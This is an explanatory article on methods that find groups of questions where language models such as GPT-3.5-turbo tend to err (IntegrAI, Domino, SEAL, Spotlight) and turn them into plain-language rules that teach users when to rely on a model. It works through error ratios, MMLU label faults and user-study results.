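# Discovering where language models err and describing it in plain-language rules for users

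## What a failure rule is and how one is made

A failure rule describes a kind of request that a particular AI model often gets wrong and gives users an instruction for handling it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to produce such rules automatically by searching a model's test results for clusters of mistakes, and then to teach the rules to the model's users. They focus mainly on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, because people ask them almost any kind of question.

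One real rule comes from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and used a system called IntegrAI to group similar questions and describe each group in a sentence. One description covered questions about "global statistics and trends, ranging from military spending to mental health disorders". The information card that participants read beforehand gave the model's accuracy as 69% overall and 42% on the subject called Global Facts. The paper lists the descriptions without their accompanying instructions, but at 42% accuracy the obvious instruction is not to rely on the model for questions about global statistics.

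Suppose a user asks what share of the world's population lives in extreme poverty, and the model confidently gives a figure. A user who has learned the rule recognises the kind of question and looks the answer up instead of relying on the figure. The figure may be right, since the model answers about two in five of these questions correctly. The rule is useful because it concerns the kind of question, so the user can apply it without knowing whether this particular answer is right.

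A failure rule should prevent overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this overreliance to a reasonable mistake. People see a large language model (LLM) compose poems and answer intricate questions, and conclude that it won't stumble on simple arithmetic. That inference would be fair for a person, but it often fails for models. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of the ChatGPT models, scored 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics in the same test.

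Rules can also tell users to rely on the model. Mozannar and colleagues taught their participants to rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for marketing questions, where the model was right 92% of the time and people 40%. IntegrAI looks for any group of questions on which users trust the model too much or too little, and bases its instruction on whether the user or the model would do better on them. Failure rules are the warnings in such a set. But a user may be even weaker than the model on a subject where the model is weak. In the 2023 study, people working alone got 52.8% of the questions right, well below the model, so "do not rely on the model" is good advice only to someone who knows the subject or has somewhere else to look. Stringham and colleagues list as an open problem how to guide a user who correctly sees that the model is likely to be wrong but cannot do the task either.

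### The test behind the rules

Both studies took their questions from MMLU, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. One of these subjects, Global Facts, tests knowledge of topics like poverty, literacy rates and life expectancy.

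MMLU is convenient for this work because a computer can grade it, since the model only has to pick a letter. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because there was no standard way to score free text. Every question also comes with a subject label, so anyone can check whether the model's mistakes cluster in particular subjects without a complex search. Labels like these, which people attached to the questions beforehand, are called meta-labels.

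A question counts as a model error whenever the model disagrees with the answer key, but the key is sometimes wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of questions in the whole benchmark are faulty, but the faults are unevenly spread. Reviewers found problems with 57% of the virology questions they examined and 26% of those on logical fallacies. Stringham and colleagues include virology among the health subjects they treat as a known weakness of GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of that apparent weakness probably comes from faults in the test, so a rule based on it could lead users to distrust the model on viruses more than they should.

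The 2023 study also made the model's weak spots easy to find. Mozannar and colleagues used 14 of the 57 subjects, choosing five on which GPT-3.5-turbo did significantly better than its average, five on which it did significantly worse and four in between. That is a sensible way to build a teaching experiment, but it guarantees clear differences to teach, which may not exist in a user's own questions.

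### Four stages

Stringham and colleagues break the making of rules into four stages.

1. Researchers choose a model and a dataset, run the model on it, and separate the questions it got right from the ones it got wrong.
2. An automatic method looks for what the wrongly answered questions have in common and produces descriptions of it.
3. The researchers turn each description into an instruction and teach it, with practice questions. Their example is "linear equations in one variable", which becomes "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable".
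4. A user study measures whether the teaching did any good.

The 2023 study was reportedly the first to carry out the whole sequence, and the only language model it did this for was GPT-3.5-turbo, on the MMLU benchmark. Teaching did not raise people's accuracy there, so the 2025 paper examines each stage separately. The order of the stages matters because each one depends on what the previous one produces. If the dataset has no examples of some kind of failure, no later stage can recover it.

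The search in the second stage usually needs a way to tell which questions resemble each other. Subject labels are not enough, because many natural groups have no label. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, gives the example of an image classifier that does badly on vintage cars, in a collection where nobody has marked which cars are vintage. The standard remedy is to have another model turn each question or picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. The lists can be treated as positions in a space, where two questions about literacy rates are close together and a question about torts is far away.

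An error region is a group of similar inputs on which the model errs more often than it does elsewhere. In IntegrAI, a region is every point within a certain radius of a centre point in the embedding space, after the algorithm has rescaled some of the dimensions. Other methods define the groups differently, and some skip the embedding and give the wrongly answered questions directly to a language model. Much of the literature calls an error region an "error slice" and the automatic search for such regions "slice discovery".

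### Which groups are worth a rule

Any set of mistakes can be divided into groups, so the process needs a test for which groups deserve a user's attention. Stringham and colleagues propose two numbers for this. W is the set of questions the model got wrong, R is the set it got right, and G is the group under consideration. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set, and ∩ gives the members that two sets share.

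coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ R|

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. (A reader who goes to the paper will find the names of the right and wrong subsets swapped in the sentence that introduces them. The formulas only make sense as given here.)

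An error ratio is easy to misread as an error rate. If a group holds w wrong answers and c right ones, then r = w/c, so w = rc, and the error rate is

w / (w + c) = rc / (rc + c) = r / (1 + r).

An error ratio of 0.5 therefore means that one answer in three is wrong, and a ratio of 1 means that half are.

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions on which a model gets 200 wrong, and three groups that a search might propose.

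| Group | Questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 100% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Global statistics | 90 | 40 | 50 | 20% | 0.80 | 44% |
| Complex problems | 700 | 150 | 550 | 75% | 0.27 | 21% |
| Literacy rates before 1900 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.5% | 5.00 | 83% |

The global statistics group is a useful one to find because it contains a fifth of all the errors, and the model is wrong on 44% of its questions, against about 18% of the other 910. A user who refuses the model's help on these questions loses 50 right answers and avoids 40 wrong ones, which is a reasonable trade if a wrong answer is much worse than having to look something up.

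The rule "complex problems" covers three quarters of the errors but is nearly useless, because the model does about as badly on those problems as on any others. A user who followed it would discard 550 right answers to avoid 150 wrong ones, and might not be able to tell a complex problem from a simple one. Stringham and colleagues use much the same phrase as their example of a pattern that is too broad, and the search methods do produce such patterns. One description from the 2023 study includes the phrase "various questions on different topics" and the detail that they have multiple options to choose from, which is true of every question on MMLU.

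The small group at the bottom has the opposite problem, because the warning is nearly always justified but almost never applies. Six questions are also too few to trust. Five errors out of six can happen by chance, and a search that tries thousands of candidate groups will turn up many such results.

So a good rule needs both numbers to be high enough, and no formula determines how high. One of the search methods in the 2025 paper ranks groups by the product of the two, but this can favor a vague group. On the invented test, the product is about 0.20 for the vague group "complex problems" and 0.16 for "global statistics".

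Stringham and colleagues use an error ratio of 0.5 as the cutoff in their own analysis, but they say the right cutoff depends on the setting. A ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might not merit a lesson for everyday use but might well in medical diagnosis. They recommend either setting the cutoff with the people affected or reporting results for a range of cutoffs, though they concede that the second option could be very expensive because each cutoff needs its own user study.

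A fixed cutoff also ignores the model's overall accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo's 69% on MMLU corresponds to an overall error ratio of about 0.45, so a group could meet a cutoff of 0.5 while being hardly worse than average. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same cutoff is far too strict. If such a model errs one time in six on a group, the group's ratio is only 0.2, even though the model is more than three times as likely to fail there as it is overall. Stringham and colleagues note that highly accurate models may need lower cutoffs. This matters more as models improve, because the remaining failures are rarer and users have had less practice in expecting them.

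### Why a machine does the searching, and who the rule is for

People could write failure rules by hand, as they already do with training material for AI tools, but the rules would need regular updating. Mozannar told MIT News, in *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, that training has to change because a model's abilities and the user's picture of them keep changing. The 2025 paper shows this on a small scale with 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 on five skills, and the newer GPT-4o had one such skill. A lesson written for the older model would have sent users of the newer one away from several kinds of problem that it could mostly do. Both models are now out of date, so someone would have to run the search again on a current model to find out whether the rule about global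 statistics still holds.

People are also not very good at spotting the patterns. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and two colleagues, participants looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an artificial AI system failed. The researchers had planted weak spots in the system, and only half of the participants identified them correctly. Those who did went on to do significantly better at the task. Automation aims to give everyone a correct description, so it is only worth using if its descriptions are more reliable than the ones people write themselves.

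Most of the search methods come from a separate line of work aimed at developers. Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino for people who want to debug an image classifier or decide whether to deploy it. They show 155 pictures that one classifier got wrong when recognising cars, and invite the reader to find the pattern by scrolling, which is slow. Domino, run on the same classifier, found a group of 15 pictures whose descriptions suggested photographs taken from inside a car. They require that the model do badly on such a group and that its members share something a human can understand. A rule for users must meet both requirements too.

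A rule for users has to meet requirements that a description for developers does not. A developer who learns that a model errs on photographs of car interiors can add such photographs to the training data, which may remove the weakness. Fifteen pictures are enough for that, and a developer can work through a list of forty weaknesses. A user cannot repair the model and can only remember the rule and notice when it applies to a new question. The rules therefore have to be few, and each has to describe something visible in the question before the answer is known. Stringham and colleagues note that errors scattered over many small types would be too numerous to remember and too specific to come up often. The developer can also open the 15 pictures to check whether "car interiors" describes them well. The user usually has only the sentence, and will apply it to the wrong questions if the wording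 is loose.

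## Finding groups of inputs where a model errs

The search for error regions starts from a set of questions with known answers, a record of which ones the model got wrong, and an embedding for each question. The goal is a short list of groups that a person can recognise and on which the model errs unusually often. These two aims conflict, because the questions the model got wrong may have nothing else in common, and the model may do no worse than usual on a recognisable topic.

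### Clustering the errors

The simplest approach uses k-means, a decades-old algorithm for sorting points into groups. SEAL, an error analysis tool that Rajani and colleagues published in 2022, finds error regions this way and then, according to Mozannar and colleagues, has a language model describe each one. K-means takes the questions' embeddings and the number of groups to make, k. It places k centres, assigns every question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its questions, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The algorithm aims to make the total squared distance between questions and their centres as small as possible.

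That objective doesn't take the model's mistakes into account, so the researcher has to do so when choosing what to cluster. Suppose a researcher clusters only the wrong answers and gets a group of 40 about US history. This is a weak spot if the model answered 60 questions on that subject, but not if it answered 600, so the researcher has to go back and count the right answers in the same part of the embedding space. Clustering all the questions together avoids this, because each group then has its own error rate. But the boundaries between groups fall where there are few questions, regardless of how the error rate changes. If the model fails on treaties and does well on elections, a single history group may contain both and have an unremarkable error rate.

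### Searching for one bad neighbourhood

Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) uses the model's errors in its search objective. It measures them by the model's loss on each question, which is near zero when the model confidently gives the right answer and grows as the model puts more probability on wrong answers. Spotlight searches the embedding space for a point whose neighbours have a high average loss, and returns that point with its neighbourhood. The neighbourhood needs a minimum size, because otherwise the one with the highest average loss would contain only the question with the highest loss.

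Most questions fall in no region, which suits failure rules because there have to be few of them. The drawback is that a plain neighbourhood extends equally far in every direction, while a real weakness may be broad along one dimension of meaning and narrow along another.

### Fitting positions and mistakes together

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took inspiration from Spotlight but went back to sorting all the items at once. Domino's input is the embedding of each item, its true label and the label that the model predicted. The method assumes that every item belongs to one of a fixed number of hidden groups. Each group has a share of the items, a bell-shaped cloud of positions in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predicted labels. The method then looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, which means maximising

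Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i indexes the items and j the groups, z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the prediction. A standard procedure called expectation-maximisation fits the groups by estimating how strongly each item belongs to each group, updating the groups from those estimates, and repeating. The output is a set of functions that assign items to groups. A group whose typical true label is "car" and whose typical prediction is "not a car" is an error region.

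The exponent γ sets how much the labels count. When γ is zero, the last two factors equal 1, which leaves ordinary clustering by position. When γ is very high, the method sorts items almost entirely by type of mistake, so all the cars the model missed go into one group regardless of what the pictures show. Someone has to choose a value of γ between these extremes.

Domino needs only the model's predictions, so it works on models that researchers can access only through a company's servers. Its way of defining types of mistakes is harder to apply to exam questions. On MMLU, the labels are the letters A to D and the order of the options is arbitrary, so the questions where the right answer is B and the model picks C have nothing in common that anyone could describe. Researchers could replace the letters with "right" and "wrong", but the method would then have less information for telling weaknesses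 apart.

### IntegrAI: what would the user gain?

Mozannar and colleagues designed IntegrAI to correct users' habits of trust, so the algorithm needs data on those habits. For each question, it takes the embedding, the model's answer, the right answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether a person relied on the model when its answer was on screen. The last two come from two preliminary studies. In one, people answer without help. In the other, they see the model's answer and can press a "Use AI" button, which counts as relying on the model. These data are hard to collect. For a task with road images, the researchers gathered them from 25 participants on 400 images, then trained small models to predict the human answers and habits for the rest.

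The search maximises the gain. A group's gain is the number of errors the user makes on its questions with present habits minus the number the user would make by following the same advice on every question, either "use the model's answer" or "ignore it".

Suppose a user always accepts the model's answers to five questions. The model is wrong on four, and the user alone would have been wrong on two.

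| Question | Model | User alone | Effect of ignoring the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | +1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | +1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 5 | right | wrong | −1 |

The user makes four errors with the present habit and two when following the advice to ignore the model, so the gain is 2.

The result depends on the user as much as on the model. If the user already ignores the model on these questions, the advice doesn't help them and the algorithm would skip the group, even though the model fails on 80% of it. The same happens if the user alone would get four of the five questions wrong, because ignoring the model would not reduce the number of errors. Searching for gain can therefore miss a serious weakness of the model on questions that people get wrong just as often, and those may be the questions on which they most need a warning.

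**The shape of a region.** IntegrAI rescales the embedding by giving each dimension a weight. To decide whether a question belongs to a region, the algorithm takes its difference from the centre in each dimension, multiplies it by that dimension's weight, and checks whether the resulting distance is below the radius:

√( Σ_d ( w_d × (x_d − c_d) )² ) < radius

Suppose there are two dimensions, and a region has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1. A question at (0.5, 3) is about 3.04 from the centre and falls outside. If the second dimension has a weight of 0.1, the distance shrinks to about 0.58 and the question falls inside. The weights let a region stretch along dimensions that don't affect the errors, which Spotlight's plain neighbourhoods cannot do. A position reflects both the question and the model's answer, so in principle a region can depend on what the model said.

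A region must contain between a minimum and a maximum share of the dataset and reach a minimum gain. It must also be consistent, meaning that at least a set fraction of its questions have the same best decision. The best decision for a question is to use the model if the user alone does worse than the model, and to ignore the model otherwise. In the example, ignoring the model is best on questions 1 to 4 (a tie counts as "ignore"), so the group is 80% consistent. The printed formula for consistency instead compares the number of agreeing questions with a fraction of the whole dataset. No region could satisfy that formula with the 80% consistency and 20% maximum size used in one of the tests, so the verbal definition must be the intended one.

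**The search.** The algorithm adds regions one at a time.

1. It starts from the user's present habits and works out, for every question, what the user would gain from each of the two pieces of advice.
2. It picks up to 100 typical questions as possible starting centres, runs a short optimisation of 200 rounds from some of them, and continues from the most promising one for 2,000 rounds. It does this once for "use the model" and once for "ignore it".
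3. It keeps the region with the larger gain, provided that the gain reaches the minimum.
4. It assumes from then on that the user follows the new advice inside that region, recalculates the gains and looks for the next region.

The search ends when it has found as many regions as the researchers asked for, or after twice that many attempts. If a question lies in several regions, a majority vote among them decides the advice.

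The recalculation in step 4 stops the algorithm from finding the same region twice, since a user who already follows the advice has nothing more to gain there. In step 2, an input is either inside a region or outside it, so a tiny shift of the centre usually changes nothing and gives no information about which way to move it. To fix this, Mozannar and colleagues replace the sharp edge with a very steep slope. They also turn the limits on size and consistency into penalties. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, so the algorithm strongly discourages regions that break these limits but doesn't rule them out. It does reject any region that falls short of the minimum gain.

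### Merging neighbouring clusters

When Stringham and colleagues re-examined IntegrAI in 2025, they also tried a method built on mapper graphs, a tool from topology for summarising the shape of a cloud of points. The method takes the questions' embeddings and the record of right and wrong answers as input. It divides the questions into 100 intervals by the length of their embedding vectors, with each interval overlapping the next by half, and then groups questions that lie densely together within each interval. Because the intervals overlap, some groups share questions, and the method links these groups to form a network of small clusters.

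The method first uses the errors in the next stage, where it takes the clusters that contain wrong answers and merges linked pairs as long as merging raises their score, which is the error ratio times the coverage. It then returns the highest-scoring groups, up to the number the researcher asks for.

This rule can merge two clusters even when the merged group has a lower error rate. In the invented test with 200 errors, the global statistics group had 40 wrong answers and 50 right ones and scored 0.16. Suppose a linked cluster has 9 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and shares no questions with that group. Together they have 49 wrong and 70 right, an error ratio of 0.70 and a coverage of 24.5%, so they score about 0.17. The method merges them because the score rises, although the error rate drops from 44% to 41%.

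In general, a group with w wrong answers and c right ones scores w²/(cW), where W is the total number of errors on the test. Adding a small cluster raises this score whenever the cluster's ratio of wrong to right answers is more than half the group's. A group with a ratio of 0.8 will therefore gain small neighbouring clusters with a ratio just above 0.4. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio over the whole of MMLU was about 0.45, so on that test the rule could take a group on which the model really was weak and add questions on which it did no worse than usual.

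### What happened when researchers planted the weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers test search methods on weaknesses they create themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one group of inputs on which the model did badly. They created these weaknesses by making a subtype rare in the data, by making the target category usually appear with an incidental feature, or by corrupting some of the labels. Some of the models were real ones trained on the altered data. Others were simulated, with random errors outside the planted groups, so there were probably no other weaknesses to find.

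In 2022, Domino recovered 36% of the planted groups, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. It still missed nearly two thirds of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this can give people a false sense of security. The risk is even greater for users, who would treat a list of failure rules as a complete list of the places to be careful.

Their scoring was also too lenient for judging failure rules. It took the ten items that a method placed most firmly in a group and counted how many came from the planted group. Users need to know where a group ends, which is hard to tell from ten good examples. The scoring also used only the best match among all the groups that a method returned, so it did not penalize extra groups that corresponded to nothing. Each of those would become a false rule in a lesson for users.

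None of these cases involved text. Mozannar and colleagues included text when they compared IntegrAI with other methods in 2023, before their study with people. They had each method find ten regions using 70% of a dataset and gave each region its best advice. On the remaining 30%, they measured how often a person and a model working together would err if the person followed the advice exactly. Most of the people in this test were simulated. For MMLU, the simulated person was right on a random half of the questions, and the model was flan-t5-xl, a small open model Google released in 2022.

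| Method | Error, road images | Error, MMLU | Error, sentiment of texts | Error, everyday photos | Agreement with planted MMLU regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 0.17 |
| Domino | 18.9% | 48.1% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 0.11 |
| K-means | 19.0% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 0.09 |
| Their own 2022 method | 18.9% | 46.1% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 0.04 |

IntegrAI was better by about a point on the road images. On MMLU it tied with k-means, which ignores gain when forming groups, and on the sentiment task it was no better than any other method. The simulated person alone would have got half the MMLU questions wrong, so the model and ten pieces of advice together removed fewer than five errors per hundred questions. For this comparison, the researchers also let a region cover up to half the dataset and turned off the consistency limit. Such a region may lower the total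 error slightly without being something a person could learn as a rule.

The last column comes from a second test, with the consistency limit at 80% and regions no larger than a fifth of the data. Mozannar and colleagues simulated the model too, making it right 95% of the time on some MMLU subjects, 60% on others and 75% on the rest. They gave the simulated person strong and weak subjects in the same way, then checked whether the regions each method found matched the ones they had planted. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of questions the two groupings treat alike, either putting both questions together or keeping them apart. Grouping at random scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

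IntegrAI's 0.17 was the best result on MMLU, but it is low, even though this should have been an easy case. The planted regions were whole school subjects, which embeddings separate well, and the drop in accuracy was large. On the road images, where the planted regions were conditions such as clear weather or night-time, IntegrAI scored 0.02 and both Domino and k-means scored 0.05. There was reason to doubt that the regions were in the right places before anyone took part in a study.

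### Searching for errors in text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a benchmark for search methods on text. It used three models that classify text rather than write it (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a comment toxic. It compared Domino with a new variant, Edisa, which replaces Domino's true labels with the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the right answer, so it also takes into account how wrong the model was. Each method learned its groups from examples with known answers, then had to identify which new examples, given without answers, the model would get wrong.

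For BERT, 63% of the examples Edisa picked were real errors, averaged over the nine tasks, against 51% for Domino and 31% for random picks. A fourth approach, which used no groups and picked the answers the model was least confident about, also reached 51%. On the other two models it beat Domino by about 3 and 10 points, but Edisa beat it on all three models. Users can't do much with these results, because they usually can't see the model's confidence and wouldn't memorise Edisa's 128 groups. The results do show that a model's uncertainty may be a better guide to its errors than the content of the text.

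Hua and colleagues removed the embeddings to measure how much the content of a text helped. The share of correct picks fell from 63% to 47% on the grammar task and from 60% to 58% on a question-answering task. The grammar figure is based on only 38 picked sentences. Giving the embeddings more weight made the results worse. At the highest weight, Edisa picked only one sentence on the grammar task, and the model had judged that sentence correctly. To explain this, they argue that the meaning of a text has no straightforward relationship with whether a model's prediction is right, so a method that relies mainly on meaning produces groups with similar accuracy.

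Hua and colleagues also planted errors in text by mixing wrong answers that shared a feature, such as a negation or a mention of a particular religion, with randomly chosen examples. They then checked how many of the planted errors each method placed in its error regions. Edisa recovered 59% of them on average and Domino 54%, but only about a fifth of what either method placed in those regions belonged there. The study covers only classification, and Hua and colleagues note that Edisa doesn't apply directly to models like the GPT series.

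A more recent idea is to let a person help with the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single mistake: GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. This might be a one-off error, or the model might generally assume that cold places are further north. The method would pick another likely case, such as whether one goes north or south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris (GPT-5 wrongly answered "South"), and ask a person whether this is the same sort of mistake. Each reply improves the method's estimate of which inputs belong to the group and helps it choose the next case to ask about.

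The experiment used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, with groups that people had defined beforehand, and took its embeddings from inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The best method identified members of one group with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Across the set-ups that worked well, requesting labels for the cases the method was least certain about required between 2% and 10% of the available labels and clearly beat requesting them for random cases.

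This saves a lot of effort, but it answers a narrower question than the other methods do. The groups were kinds of comment, such as those mentioning women or those to which readers had reacted with "disagree". The accuracy measures how well the method recognised these comments, not whether Llama did worse on them. Someone also had to know which group to look for. The method could be useful when a researcher has noticed a suspicious mistake and wants to know how far the problem extends.

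### Where the search goes wrong

The main problem is that embeddings group questions by subject, while a model's mistakes may have another cause. For example, a model may often misread questions containing the word "except". These questions come up in anatomy, law and marketing, and the embeddings place them with other questions on the same subjects. A search that draws boundaries in the embedding space will probably find no region for them, or will find a few subjects where "except" is common, and the resulting rule will describe the subject instead of the word. A user who follows that rule will distrust the model on anatomy but still trust it on tax law questions that contain "except".

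In the 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues gave IntegrAI each question's embedding and the name of its subject, and nearly every region it returned was a subject or a mixture of subjects, such as marketing, sociology, logical fallacies or US politics. Some of these may be real weaknesses or strengths, but the method had little chance of returning other kinds of regions. They also ran it on embeddings of the model's one-sentence explanations, which could in principle group questions by how the model approached them, and got two more regions. In the toxicity experiment of Zhang and colleagues, groups marked by particular words, such as comments about Christians, took a few hundred labels to learn, while learning of some groups that depended on readers' reactions barely improved with a thousand.

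Using the model's own internal activations as the embedding may only partly solve this problem, even though the cause of a mistake must be somewhere in the model. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, a general-purpose embedding beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue, presumably because it had to represent the clue to rely on it. So activations may help with some causes of error, but researchers would have to know which kind they were dealing with.

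A second limitation is that people choose the number of regions. K-means needs k in advance, Domino needs the number of hidden groups, and IntegrAI stops at the number requested. With too few regions, a method merges unrelated weaknesses, and with too many it splits one weakness into fragments that each need their own rule. Nobody knows the right number before the search. Stringham and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of IntegrAI by asking for exactly as many regions as there were known weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a researcher could not do it with a new model. Stringham and colleagues also had to set by hand the limits on region size (3% to 20% of the data) and the consistency (0.33, to match their cutoff of one wrong answer in three).

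In principle, IntegrAI's minimum gain could determine the number of regions, because the search would stop when no remaining region met it. The minimum in the offline tests was 2 answers, so a region could qualify if its advice corrected two more answers than it spoiled, even though the smallest region allowed on the MMLU data held roughly a hundred questions.

Differences of that size arise by chance. Suppose a model gets 31% of all questions wrong, as GPT-3.5-turbo did on MMLU, and its errors have no pattern. Dividing 10,000 questions into 500 groups of 20 gives each group about a 6% chance of having ten or more wrong answers. Around 30 groups will therefore have an error rate of at least 50%, and each will look like a real pattern. Larger groups help, since a group of 100 will almost never reach 50% by chance. But with a cutoff at an error ratio (wrong answers to right answers) of 0.5,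 more than a quarter of the groups of 100 would still pass, because that ratio is an error rate of 33%, close to the model's average. A search that adjusts the centre, radius and weights of each region to get the highest score is in effect trying far more than 500 groups.

The usual safeguard against false discoveries is to count the errors again on new questions from the same region. In this example, about 2 of the 30 false discoveries would survive the second count. Mozannar and colleagues measured the overall error of their simulated teams on held-out questions, which checks the regions as a set but doesn't show which individual regions are real. To choose which categories to list on the information card for participants, they tested each category separately at the usual 5% threshold. They did not correct for the number of tests, noting that with so many categories a correction might leave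 many of the results insignificant. At that threshold, testing all 57 MMLU subjects would produce about three significant differences even for a model that was equally good at every subject.

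## Turning a group of errors into a sentence

People can't tell by eye whether a new question falls in a region defined by numbers, so a language model next describes the region in a sentence. Users then apply this sentence as a rule to every question it seems to fit, including questions far outside the region.

A summary of the questions in a region will usually fit those questions, but it may also fit hundreds of others. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the model got 40 of the 90 global statistics questions wrong and 160 of the other 910. Suppose a sentence fits 72 of the 90, including 32 of the 40 errors, and also fits some share of the other 910, on which the model errs at the same rate as on the 910 overall.

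| Share of the other 910 questions that the sentence fits | Questions it fits in all | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 254 | 64 | 25% |
| 10% | 163 | 48 | 29% |
| 2% | 90 | 35 | 39% |
| 0% | 72 | 32 | 44% |

The sentence describes the region equally well in all four rows. But in the top row the rule is hardly better than a warning about random questions, because the model gets 20% of all the test questions wrong. The questions outside a region usually far outnumber those inside it, so a sentence that also matches even a small share of them can ruin the rule.

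### Labels that use only the group's members

In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the examples in one cluster and asked for a short, precise label. The prompt contained no examples from outside the cluster, so nothing in it showed what set the cluster apart. With more than about 25 examples, the labels became generic, such as "restaurant reviews" for a group of restaurant reviews. The researchers therefore split large clusters until each had fewer than 25 members, and left the remaining generic labels out of their results table.

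Even the specific labels fitted many inputs that the model got right. SEAL clusters only the 2% of examples with the highest loss. A small language model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95% accuracy. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer always has a higher loss than a right one, so the clusters contained only errors. GPT-3 labelled one cluster "club reviews", but the small model was right on 90% of all 574 reviews that matched this label. A user who rejected the model's answers on all club reviews would reject nine right answers for every wrong one. The error rate was much higher for "waterfront business reviews", but only 11 reviews matched that label, and the model got three of them wrong.

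Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, picks a description from a list of thousands of ready-made phrases instead of generating text. It uses an embedding that covers both pictures and words, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". Domino averages the embeddings of the pictures in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the remainder. For photographs taken inside cars, the group's average would lie close to "car", which is true of every car picture. Subtracting the average for all car pictures leaves what is unusual about this group, so a phrase about car interiors is more likely to rank first.

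For the weaknesses that the researchers planted in photographs, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. The right name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of cases. The first figure matters more for failure rules, because each rule needs a single description. Domino can choose only from a prepared list of phrases, which may not include one for a weakness that combines several conditions.

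### IntegrAI's loop

Mozannar and colleagues designed their method to address two problems that arise when a language model simply summarizes a region. The region can contain thousands of examples, too many to show the model at once, and the summary may not distinguish them from examples outside the region. The method needs text for every example, so it uses captions for pictures.

1. It draws 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and asks a language model for a short sentence that summarises the inside examples and contrasts them with the outside ones.
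2. It turns this sentence into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of all the examples. It picks the outside example most similar to the sentence and the inside example least similar to it.
3. It adds these two examples to the lists and asks the language model for a new sentence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the last sentence.

The sentence probably covers the outside example in step 2 by mistake and probably misses the inside example. The prompt doesn't include the previous sentence, so the language model writes a new summary each time from slightly longer lists.

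In one example from the paper, the region contains pictures of highways at night without cars. The first sentence, "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather", left out the absence of cars because the captions mention cars only when a picture contains them. The algorithm then picked the caption "city street during the night with clear weather with a lot cars" from outside the region and "highway during the night with clear weather" from inside it. Given these, the language model described a clear highway at night and contrasted it with busy city streets. After one more round, the sentence became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

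The final sentence is better than the first, but it still fits pictures outside the region, because a highway with three cars on it is also uncongested. The example also shows a weakness in how the algorithm picks its corrections. The first sentence was about highways, so the busy city street was not a real counterexample, but a busy highway at night would have been. The algorithm looks for examples with similar embeddings, which is only a rough substitute for checking whether the sentence is true of them. It also stops after a fixed number of rounds without counting how many examples the final sentence fits inside and outside the region.

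### How much the outside examples helped

To test the descriptions, Mozannar and colleagues used photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They defined each region as all the photographs that contain a particular object, such as an apple, and used the 73 objects that appeared in at least 50 photographs. Each method used the captions to describe each region in a word. The main score was the similarity between the embeddings of the description and the object's name, where 100 is a perfect match.

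| Method | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| The most representative existing caption | 39.8 |
| SEAL | 44.1 |
| IntegrAI without outside examples | 65.1 |
| IntegrAI with outside examples, first sentence | 67.0 |
| IntegrAI after 5 rounds | 66.0 |
| IntegrAI after 10 rounds | 68.0 |
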